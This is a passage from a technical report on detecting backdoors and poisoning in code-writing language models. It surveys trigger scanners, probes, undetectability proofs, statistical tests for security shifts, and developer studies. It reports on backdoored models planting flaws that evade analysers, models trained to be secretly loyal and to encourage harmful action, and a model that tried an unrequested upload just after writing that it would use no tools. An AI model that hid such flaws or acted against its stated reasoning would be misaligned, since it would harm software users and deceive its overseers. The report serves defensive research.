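For Llama 2, this means trying 32,000 starting tokens instead of $32{,}000^7$ possible seven-token payloads. Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and six kinds of attack. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.98, meaning a randomly chosen backdoored model scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 98% of the time. Five older methods, adapted for language models, averaged 0.61. Three of the tested models were closed models the researchers had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). BAIT needs the probability of each possible token, which a provider has for its own model but a customer may not have.

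BAIT did less well in later tests. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports detection rates between 43% and 92% in three families of poisoned models. In a fourth family, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. It often settled on a harmless phrase that scored higher than the real payload, so it needed another language model to judge which phrases looked suspicious. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors triggered by the length of the input, and BAIT also failed to flag models that contained them.

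### Recovering the trigger from the model's memory

Searching for the trigger directly is difficult even with access to the weights. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that the number of possible phrases is enormous, and that some words have a strong effect without any backdoor. In a model that rates reviews, for example, the word "magnificent" pushes the rating towards "positive" because of its ordinary meaning.

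Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found a way to shorten the search. Models memorise some of their training data, and the poisoned models they studied had memorised the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. The output often contains whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

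The scanner then looks for strings that recur in this output, using a technique biologists apply to DNA. It tests short pieces of these strings for three signs of a trigger: the model's answer becomes more predictable, the answer differs from what the model would normally write, and the model gives the piece little attention while processing the rest of the prompt. Finally, it places the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike, or at least doubles the share of code in which the static analyser CodeQL finds a vulnerability.

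The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile phrase, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. It raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models in the fixed-phrase test, but with so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Recovering part of the trigger is often enough. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

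The scanner is attractive to a provider that adopts open weights because it needs no training data and no guess about the trigger. But its final step depends on CodeQL, and CodeBreaker's disguised flaws were designed to get past such analysers. Bullwinkel and colleagues also planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, with fixed triggers, whereas a model may not memorise a few hundred poisoned documents from pretraining well enough to repeat them. Editing the weights directly, as in Lazarus, may leave no training examples in the model's memory.

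Finding a working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched for triggers in code models trained on clean data, across 44 combinations of model, task and target, and found that these unplanted triggers, or "natural backdoors", were common. For example, if a variable name happens to appear mostly in buggy training files, a bug-detection model may treat the name itself as a sign of a bug. These triggers were weaker than planted ones, but an attacker could still use them. A provider that finds a trigger should fix the problem whether or not the trigger was planted, and look for evidence of tampering in its data and access records.

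### Searching for a named weakness in code

BAIT works poorly on code for two reasons. First, the model changes file and variable names to suit each program, so the same planted flaw can appear as different tokens, and BAIT misses it. Second, clean code can be highly repetitive. After the word "month", a model may list January, February and March whatever the prompt was, and BAIT mistakes the list for a payload.

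*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* presents CodeScan, a scanner designed to avoid both problems. Its developers include the lead author of the CodeBreaker attack. Like BAIT, CodeScan adds each token in a vocabulary to 20 ordinary prompts, but it has the model generate up to 60 tokens and then compares the structure of the results. It parses each line of code into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the line's grammar, and replaces variable names, constants and function arguments with placeholders, so that two lines that open different files under different variable names look the same.

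Suppose the first lines of the 20 completions fall into groups of 12, 5 and 3 with the same structure. CodeScan follows the largest group, because it has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the next. It then compares the second lines within that group, and continues until the completions diverge. When no group leads clearly, it calculates the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

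where $p_i$ is each group's share of the completions. If $H$ is more than 85% of its maximum, the completions have too little in common and CodeScan stops there. Otherwise, it follows the two largest groups.

Replacing the arguments could hide a flaw, since a single argument can turn off a security check. CodeScan therefore restores each argument using its most common version in the original code. It flags the model if GPT-5 mini judges that the reconstructed code contains the weakness the tester named.

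The developers tested 117 models. Of these, 111 had about 7 billion parameters (84 poisoned and 27 clean), and the other six were larger and all poisoned. They used four attacks: Schuster and colleagues' undisguised poison, the poison hidden in comments, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker. The three weaknesses were the page-rendering flaw, disabled checks on security certificates, and services left open to every network the computer is on. The table covers the 111 smaller models.

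| Method | Planted flaw recovered, of 84 poisoned models | False alarms on clean models | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 8 | 70% | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT, with GPT-5 mini checking its results | 18 | 0% | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-5 mini checking all completions | 77 | 11% | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 81 | 7% | 1.0 hour |

CodeScan's average F1 score was about 0.98. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of real cases found:

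$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models, so its recall was perfect, but it recovered the wrong code in three of them. The developers counted those three as false alarms. They calculated F1 on the poisoned models only, so the 7% false-alarm rate on clean models did not lower the score.

GPT-5 mini did almost as well without the structural comparison, which suggests that most of CodeScan's ability to detect flaws comes from the language model. The comparison mainly saves time and money. If the other methods reached the six-hour limit, CodeScan's developers helped them by letting them use the result from the payload's true first token, which a real tester wouldn't know.

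Newer models are much better than GPT-4 at recognising disguised flaws, which is reassuring for a provider that reviews training data with a current model. When told which weakness to look for, GPT-4 recognised 23% of the flaws it had disguised, while GPT-5 mini recognised 98%. CodeScan also caught one model trained on a flaw that GPT-5 had disguised to evade its own detection.

Poisoning less data did not help attackers evade CodeScan, which recovered the payload even at poisoning rates too low for the attack to work reliably. Using several versions of the flaw worked slightly better. In one model poisoned with three versions of the page-rendering flaw, CodeScan missed one, but that version was a weak attack, appearing as the model's first answer on only one of 20 triggered prompts.

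Scanning for more weaknesses would make a false alarm more likely. If each weakness had an independent 7.4% chance of a false alarm, scanning a clean model for ten weaknesses would have a 54% chance of raising at least one. False alarms should usually be quick to resolve, since CodeScan shows the code that caused each alarm.

### Flaws outside the list and long agent tasks

CodeScan works only if the tester names the weakness and supplies suitable prompts. In the experiments, each prompt ended just before the line where the flaw could appear. The scanner also worked on two further weaknesses, but a scan for five weaknesses does not test for a sixth. A provider could scan for more, since each weakness takes about an hour for a model of this size. Writing the prompts would take more work, because someone has to know where in a program each weakness would occur.

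Some flaws would be hard to find even with a complete list. A missing permission check has no first token, because the attack is to leave the check out. The subtle flaws in the 2028 scenario also vary with each codebase, so they may have no common structure to recover. The CodeScan paper tests Python completions of at most 60 tokens and mentions agents only as a possible extension.

Applying the same method to full agent sessions would take a very large amount of compute. Trying 32,000 starting tokens on 20 tasks takes 640,000 runs, so at 100,000 tokens per session, scanning for one weakness would take up to 64 billion tokens. It's also unclear where in a long session a tester should insert the starting token, since the agent may plant the flaw after reading dozens of files.

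A provider can instead run a smaller number of complete tasks in pairs. The two versions of each task differ only in a suspected trigger, such as a customer's name in the file paths, and the provider compares how many vulnerabilities the agent writes in each. This could reveal an omitted check as well as an inserted flaw. But the provider has to guess the trigger, and some guesses will depend on who might have a reason to attack.

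### Knowing who benefits

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how much such a guess helps. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged harmful action. Otherwise they behaved normally. The task did not involve code.

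Each model showed the loyalty in about 70% of 200 suitable test conversations. The loyalty appeared in at most 2.5% of 200 similar conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of 100 conversations about a different politician. The training data included refusals in both situations, which made the behaviour more selective.

The researchers then tried five fixed tests, such as asking the model about its loyalties or writing the start of a confession for it to finish. Each test had ten prompts, and they ran each one three times, giving 30 answers per test for each model and level of knowledge.

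| What the tester knew | Confirmed detections in the three models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 answers |
| Models can be secretly loyal to someone | 0 of 450 |
| The above, and the kind of conversation that activates the loyalty | 0 of 450 |
| That a secret loyalty may exist, and which politician benefits | 21 of 450 (about 5%) |

Knowing the beneficiary helped more than knowing the activating condition. The best result, 17% (five of 30 answers), came from questioning the 7-billion-parameter model directly. Even a detection rate of 5% per answer is useful, because a tester can ask thousands of questions and the original, untrained models gave no confirmed false alarms in these tests.

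Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, did little better. It ran 20 conversations per model for each amount of information it was given, and couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from the originals until it was given both the beneficiary and the activating condition. The loyalty then appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the loyal models. However, the smallest original model gave similar answers in 70% of its conversations, so the auditor also needed conversations about other politicians for comparison.

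Testing every combination of 100 possible beneficiaries and 100 conditions, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 200,000 conversations. A provider would do better to start with likely targets, such as government contractors, banks and its own competitors.

Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mixture. Among those it rated most concerning, five of seven were poisoned at a poison rate of 12.5%, three of five at 6.25%, and one of three at 3.125%. These numbers are very small, and the poisoned conversations openly encouraged violence, which is easier to recognise than code that merely skips a check would be.

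The poison rates were also high. Across the three mixtures, Claude Haiku gave its top rating to roughly 40% of the poisoned conversations and 2% of the clean ones. At a poison rate of 0.2%, as in the CodeGen experiments, only about one in 30 top-rated conversations would be poisoned. Reviewing all the top-rated conversations could still be manageable for a small fine-tuning dataset, but not for a pretraining corpus.

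The study also provides some evidence that complex behaviour is harder to plant than a fixed payload. With the same training method, a fixed phrase with a fixed trigger worked every time after 896 examples, while the loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. If subtle, adaptable flaws in code are similarly hard to teach, an attacker would need much more poison for them than for a single command, which would also make the poison easier to find in the data.

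### Reading the model's internal activity

A tester who has the weights can also examine the model's internal activity as it writes. A probe is a simple classifier that uses this activity, represented as long lists of numbers, to estimate whether the model is in a particular state. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes to detect when the *Sleeper Agents* models were about to misbehave. The probes separated normal from backdoored behaviour with high accuracy.

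Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a tester needs prompts that activate the backdoor. On other prompts, the backdoor may be inactive, leaving nothing for the probe to detect. Probes may therefore be more useful after release, when customers' own files can supply the trigger. Lamerton and Roger add that it is unknown whether probes would work on models trained to evade them.

Other methods try to identify what a model has learned without waiting for the behaviour to appear. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, one group trained a model with a hidden objective and other teams tried to discover it. Lamerton and Roger report that some teams succeeded with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features a person can interpret. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. The experiment shows that access to a model's internals can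 help, but a broad objective probably leaves more traces than a backdoor that responds to one company's name.

None of these methods can certify that a large model has no backdoor. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote that security researchers had still not agreed on a practical defence that works at scale.

### What the undetectability theorems prove

Some backdoors may be impossible to find by any practical test. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for certain classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In their setting, an attacker trains the model and keeps a secret key. The key lets the attacker make a small change to any input that switches the model's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $T$ gives nearly the same results on an honestly trained model $h$ and a backdoored model $\tilde h$:

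$$\left|\Pr[T(h)=1]-\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]\right| \leq \text{negl}(\lambda).$$

Here $\lambda$ measures the length of the key, and $\text{negl}(\lambda)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/\lambda^c$ for every constant $c$. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of $\lambda$.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a way to hide a backdoor in any classifier from black-box testing. The method assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature and changes the answer if it is. The component contains only the public key, and nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. A tester who sends inputs and reads the answers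 therefore has practically no chance of finding an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Someone who examines the weights still can't produce the trigger, but might notice the component that checks signatures.

The white-box result is stronger but applies to far fewer models. It shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple methods that start with a layer of random numbers and train only the layer after it. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but chooses the "random" numbers to contain a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. For one of the two methods, that problem is as hard as the lattice problems behind much post-quantum cryptography.

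Language models don't fit this setting, because training changes all their layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting numbers could survive normal training. Anyone who sees an original input and its altered version can also work out the key to the white-box backdoor and reuse it.

Later work has extended parts of these results. According to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A defender with the weights can't efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor. This guarantee differs from white-box undetectability because the defender might still notice that something unusual is there. Christiano and colleagues (2025) studied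 a defender who only has to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. They showed that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions a computer can efficiently learn from examples but, under strong cryptographic assumptions, not for every function a reasonably small circuit can compute.

In all these constructions, the attacker controls the weights, the function the model computes or the random numbers used in training. Someone who only plants data controls none of these. Goldwasser and colleagues thought backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable, because existing statistical methods could find traces of them.

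Kaneko proved a related limit. If poisoned examples can teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers, a defender with similar examples, each marked as triggered or not, can learn the rule by running the same training process. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoned examples to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy version, the trigger depended on the number at one secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers with a secret key, and both sides' models did no better than guessing.

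This approach requires examples of the trigger, so a provider can't use it to detect a backdoor before release. But a provider that has found enough examples can work out the general rule instead of blocking triggers one by one. Kaneko also showed that a defender who knows the payload can sometimes generate the examples automatically. Generated examples worked as well as correctly marked ones when the trigger required one or two phrases, but usually failed when it required ten.

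The theorems therefore show that no test can rule out every backdoor, but they don't show that real ones are undetectable. BAIT, CodeScan and Microsoft's scanner all found backdoors that researchers had planted with published methods. Cryptographic triggers are also harder to use, because the attacker has to get a signed string into the files that the model reads. The comment conventions in the 2028 scenario avoid that problem, but a tester who guesses them can activate the backdoor.

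A provider that trains its own model can further protect itself against the white-box construction by having someone outside the training team generate and record the random numbers for each run. Nobody on the team can then choose numbers with a hidden pattern. A provider that adopts another organisation's weights can't do this, because the publisher chose the numbers before the provider received the model.

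## Detecting a small shift in the security of generated code after release

Once customers start using a model, the provider sees requests from the attacker's targets, which it didn't have during testing. If a backdoor makes the model do something conspicuous, such as upload a file to an unfamiliar server, one sighting can be enough to start an investigation. Output shaping is much harder to spot, because it changes only how often ordinary-looking flaws appear. To notice a change, someone has to know the normal rate of these flaws and measure the rate precisely.

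### How often current models write exploitable code

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. For each task, they removed code from a project (some functions, whole files or a large part of the repository) and asked a coding agent to rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether an attack based on the original vulnerability succeeded against the running program. Six agents each attempted every task once at their highest reasoning setting, with up to 500 turns and no internet access.

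The best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and resisted the attack on 25.1% of tasks. The other five did so on 16.4% to 24.7%. Most of the failures were programs that worked but were insecure. GPT-5.6-Sol's code worked on 89.1% of tasks but was also secure on only 24.7%, so a customer who ran only functional tests would have accepted a vulnerable program on about two-thirds of tasks.

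These rates are higher than a programmer would see in everyday work, because every task contained a known trap and the researchers favoured the harder ones. The rate also depends on how the request is worded. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose only from 18.0% to 19.1%.

Veracode, which sells tools for finding software flaws, sets easier tasks. A model completes a single function that it could write safely or unsafely, and the company's static analyser checks the result. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reports a known flaw in 45% of cases, averaged over all models and tasks. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) covers the summer round, in which the best of eleven new models passed 68% of the tests and six others passed between 50% and 53%.

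The normal rate also varies with the type of flaw. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the six agents together succeeded on 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, but on only 0.7% where the code had to withhold sensitive information that the description didn't mention. An attacker would therefore have little need to plant flaws of the second type in similar projects.

### How many samples it takes to detect a shift

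Suppose that a sound model writes exploitable code for 40% of requests, and that a tester compares it with a model that may be compromised. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none (its significance level). The number of samples needed from each model is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

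where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' rates of exploitable code. The values of $z$ come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 for a 5% significance level and 0.84 for 80% power.

| Effect of the tampering | Overall rate | Samples needed from each model |
|---|---|---|
| Five more flawed results per 100 requests | 45% | About 1,500 |
| One more flawed result per 100 requests | 41% | About 38,000 |
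| Always flawed, but only in one request in 10,000 | 40.006% | About 1 billion |

The last row shows why a narrow trigger is useful to an attacker. The model would have written flawed code for 40% of the triggered requests anyway, so the tampering raises the overall rate by only $0.6 \times 0.0001$, or 0.006 percentage points. The sample size needed to detect this increase grows with the inverse square of its size.

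A tester who knows the context needs only a few samples. Given five requests in that context, the compromised model would produce five flawed programs, which a sound model would do with a probability of $0.4^5$, or about 1%.

Random sampling takes so many requests because planted flaws are hard to detect among the much more common ordinary ones. If the model never otherwise wrote the payload, 30,000 random requests would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, even if only one request in 10,000 contained the trigger.

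The formula assumes that the samples are independent, that both models receive the same mix of requests, and that the tester makes only one comparison. A provider that checked 100 types of customer at the 5% level would expect about five false alarms from a sound model. A threshold strict enough to avoid them would raise the first figure in the table from about 1,500 to about 3,600 for each comparison.

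The calculation also assumes a perfect flaw detector, and real ones make many mistakes. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), researchers asked models to judge whether individual functions were vulnerable. Every general-purpose frontier model wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of the harmless ones. A security-specialised model did best, with 9.7% false alarms, and its other scores imply that it caught about 84% of the real flaws. With that detector, true flaw rates of 40% and 45% would be measured as roughly 40% and 43%, and the tester would need about 2,700 samples from each model.

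Random mistakes by the detector only increase the number of samples the test needs. The more serious problem is that an attacker can choose flaws the detector misses, as Yan and colleagues did with CodeBreaker, and then no number of samples would reveal the change.

A large provider handles enough requests to collect 38,000 samples, but it may have more trouble finding a sound model for comparison. The security of code from its previous model will differ for innocent reasons, and probably by more than a careful attacker would need, since Veracode's results for models from the same season differ by as much as 18 percentage points. Comparing the code one model writes for different customers avoids this problem, and several security companies have tried it.

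### Qwen3-Coder and the named customer

In October 2026 the AI company Hirundo tested the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo had the model build the same web service 190 times for each of several customers, changing only a phrase in the system prompt that said who the code was for. Users of the service could sign up, log in and store a secret. Hirundo then ran every app that would start and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, an academic benchmark.

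Qwen3-Coder produced a hackable app 70% of the time for a US defence contractor and 59% of the time for a Chinese one, according to 三村 (2026), *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, a Japanese news article about the test. The difference is 11 percentage points, or 19% relative to the Chinese contractor's rate.

With 190 apps for each customer, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 1 to 21 points. A model that wrote equally secure code for both customers would produce a gap this large about 2.5% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold, but Hirundo reports three such gaps, and a standard correction for three comparisons would lower the threshold to 1.7%. The two rates alone also don't show whether the American customer gets worse code than usual or the Chinese customer gets better code than usual.

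The second gap involved a Hong Kong democracy group. Apps written for it were 28% more likely to let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets. The third gap came from a smaller test, with 70 apps per prompt, in which the system prompt also asked for secure code. In that test, apps written for the US contractor were 27% more likely to be hackable than apps written for a neutral customer.

Hirundo has a commercial interest in the result. It publishes a modified Qwen3-Coder from which it says it has removed alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and it reports that all three gaps disappeared in this version. Luria argues that this proves the vulnerability is in the weights. Since Hirundo ran the model itself and changed only the prompt, any real difference must have come from the weights, but the test doesn't show how it got there. With a few hundred apps, a test that finds no gap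 can't rule out a fairly large one. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that no independent replication or response from the Qwen team had appeared by 1 November.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the Booz Allen tests

CrowdStrike had found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Its researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, one of which named no customer. They sent the model each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt described no customer, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

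These figures are also uncertain. Each description had only 250 responses, which were not fully independent because they came from five attempts at each of the same 50 tasks. If none of the 120 customer descriptions had an effect, about six would still differ significantly from the baseline by chance. The example with the Tibetan control system also changed both the type of system and the place. A pattern of worse code across descriptions mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, is harder to dismiss as chance than any one of those results.

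A language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 responses. The 9% error rate is slightly larger than the 8.2-point difference between 19% and 27.2%. If the judge made the same errors for every customer, they would be more likely to hide a real gap than to create a false one, but the judge might also have marked code more harshly if it saw the word "Tibet". CrowdStrike may have a commercial interest in the result because it sells security software, though it does not sell a corrected version of the model.

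A third study, Booz Allen's 2026 technical appendix *What's in America's Code?*, reports the largest change. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when the prompt said that the code was for a US federal agency. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 5% and 20%, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and that of Claude Opus 4.6, the only American model, fell by 18%. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* adds that Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, and that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and government technology services.

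Booz Allen planned 3,389 runs but could score only 1,016 because the models refused so many requests. If those were spread evenly over the five models and 27 customer descriptions, each combination would have fewer than eight scored runs. The company warns that an acceptance test with one run per prompt measures a single sample, not the model's usual behaviour. Its 130% figure may have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Hirundo's test of another version of Qwen3-Coder found a much smaller effect, though it used a different measure and different customers.

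### Why a shift doesn't reveal intent

The results of all three studies can be explained without an attacker. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training a model to do so may have taught it to associate some groups with something bad, which then made its work for them worse in general. Researchers call this kind of spillover "emergent misalignment". CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. Booz Allen also does not claim deliberate insertion, according to Help Net Security, but Luria describes both companies' results as early evidence of backdoors.

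More mundane causes could contribute. A request from a defence contractor may lead the model to write a larger app with more features, which gives attackers more places to attack, or to imitate a different part of its training data. The fall in Claude's score shows that naming a government customer can also make a model's code more secure, perhaps because the model associates such customers with strict standards.

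An attacker, a censorship policy and an accident of the training data could all produce the same gap between 70% and 59%. Telling them apart takes other evidence, such as poisoned training files, records of who changed a checkpoint, or a trigger too specific to have arisen by accident. The type of flaw may also help, because a spy wants one that is predictable and that rivals won't find. Many copies of one unusual weakness would therefore be more suspicious than a general rise in common ones. The Qwen3-Coder gap would make a poor weapon, since anyone with a public set of exploits could also break into 59% of the Chinese contractor's apps.

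Even conspicuous behaviour can be hard to interpret. In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere said that another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a test string to a server in Beijing during a security evaluation, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), Cohere couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate, and outside researchers thought it was more likely a quirk of training. The behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model answered normally when Cohere ran the same prompt again.

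Cohere found the attempt because its test environment blocked an upload that had nothing to do with the task. Cohere then gave the model the beginning of the model's own command and sampled hundreds of continuations. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026) reports that in 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to contact an internal address from which cloud servers can obtain credentials. Knowing the context made a very rare event common enough to study, but the cause was still unknown.

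### Whether programmers would notice

Someone reviewing the code could catch a planted flaw without statistics. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, tested how often developers catch such flaws, using 30 professionals from three companies. They poisoned a CodeGen model with 6.1 billion parameters, using the TrojanPuzzle method, and built it into a code editor. Ten developers used it to generate whole snippets on request, ten used it to complete lines, and ten had no AI tool but could search the web. None knew the model was poisoned. The table shows the share of developers whose finished code contained each flaw.

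| Flaw | Snippets on request | Line completion | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Command injection | 70% | 50% | 20% |

In the group that requested snippets, 33 of the 34 flaws came directly from the poisoned suggestions. In the line-completion group, only 13 of the 24 flaws came from the tool, mainly because these developers began by copying code from the web. Security experience didn't help much. Eight of the people with a poisoned tool worked in cybersecurity, and none of them used a secure encryption key. Several said in interviews that they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available.

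The SQL injection row shows how ordinary mistakes can hide an attack. Nine of the ten developers without AI wrote that flaw themselves. The group that requested snippets also had nine SQL flaws, all of them planted, so an audit of finished software would have found no increase in that group.

Oh and colleagues had no group with an unpoisoned AI tool, so they can't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of using any AI assistant. The tasks were invented and unrelated to the participants' jobs, and developers may take more care with code that their employer will run.

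The more recent *Beware EviLLM* study put no time limit on its participants. Its attack works through altered ChatGPT settings or a malicious browser extension, without changing the model. Seven of the eight participants exposed to the altered settings missed the flaws, as did ten of the thirteen exposed to the extension. Most participants were graduate students with security training. Only two of the 21 reported anything odd. One submitted the vulnerable code anyway, and the other removed it but thought someone else had left it on the clipboard.

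Participants who had considered that an AI tool's output might be malicious tended to miss fewer flaws. The researchers tested nine such factors on 21 people and asked about this one after the task, so the result is weak evidence that a warning would help. Neither study tested coding agents, whose output would probably be even harder to review line by line because they write much more code at a time.

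### Anthropic's unexplained faults

The faults in Anthropic's service in 2025 show that a change in a widely used model can go unexplained for weeks even when nobody is trying to hide it. On 5 August, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, initially 0.8%, to the wrong servers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, users complained within days, but the company could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August.

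By then two more faults had appeared, one in the settings of some servers and one in the compiler for the chips that run the model. Each affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it distributed requests, which made the routing error much worse, and it did not immediately connect this change with the new complaints. It began deploying a routing fix on 4 September and finished on its own service by 16 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, declares it resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

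About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because once the system had sent a user's request to the wrong server, it tended to send the next ones there too. The settings fault was easier to recognise because it could put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic reversed it after eight days.

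Two of the reasons for the delay would also make an attack harder to detect. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made the failures hard to examine. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on the live service.

Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026. In March, a change to Claude Code's software made the agent forget its earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the bug passed several human and automated code reviews and every stage of testing, and that Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. In April, after weeks of internal tests had shown no problem, the company added an instruction to keep answers short. It removed the instruction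 after a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop in performance.

In both years, the company found the problem through users' complaints. Users complain when an agent forgets what it was doing or prints Thai in the middle of a sentence. When code works but skips a permission check, users see no problem to report, so a shift in security could last much longer than six weeks.

### Paired prompts and fixed test suites

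For a suspected target, paired prompts that differ in only one detail are probably the most efficient test. Task difficulty affects both sides of a pair equally, so pairing removes much of the variation between samples. In the 40% and 45% example, the results of independent samples would differ in 49% of pairs, and the test would need about 1,500 pairs. If the results differed in only 20% of pairs, about 620 pairs would be enough.

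With customers' permission, a provider can build the pairs from real requests by replacing identifying details and running the task again. The customer's files may contain a trigger that nobody at the provider would think of. However, the provider still has to replace the detail that acts as the trigger. If the trigger is a comment style and the test changes only the company's name, the code from both runs will contain the flaw and the comparison will miss it.

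Comparing customers' code without pairing would be misleading because customers write different kinds of software. Wu and colleagues found that success rates ranged from 10.4% of tasks in PHP to 30.0% in C, largely because the tasks in each language involved different weaknesses.

Fixed test suites are better suited to detecting a general shift. The provider can run the same tasks on every release and on the live service, and investigate any change it can't explain. From a base of 40%, a suite of 450 tasks could reliably detect only a rise of at least about nine percentage points. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) presents CQBench, a suite of 27,346 tasks in Python, Java and C, which is enough to detect a rise of about 1.2 points. The suite can be that large because static analysers check the code, but this means it would miss flaws designed to evade them. The researchers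 also chose tasks that their baseline models had failed, so comparing other models with those baselines is unfair to the baselines.

Published test suites become less useful as models learn the answers. *Recall not reasoning*, by Endor Labs, which sells code-security tools, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code appeared to write secure code on 23.5% of tasks, but the figure fell to 14.5% after corrections that included removing leaked answers. That nine-point correction is larger than the shifts a provider would be looking for. An attacker can also train a model to behave well on tests it recognises. A provider therefore needs some private tasks and has to replace them from time to time.

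### Review by another model

A second model can review code before the customer accepts it. Its main advantage is that it can remove a flaw whatever the cause, even if nobody has detected a shift. It should come from another provider and be built on a different base model, so that the two models are less likely to share a backdoor.

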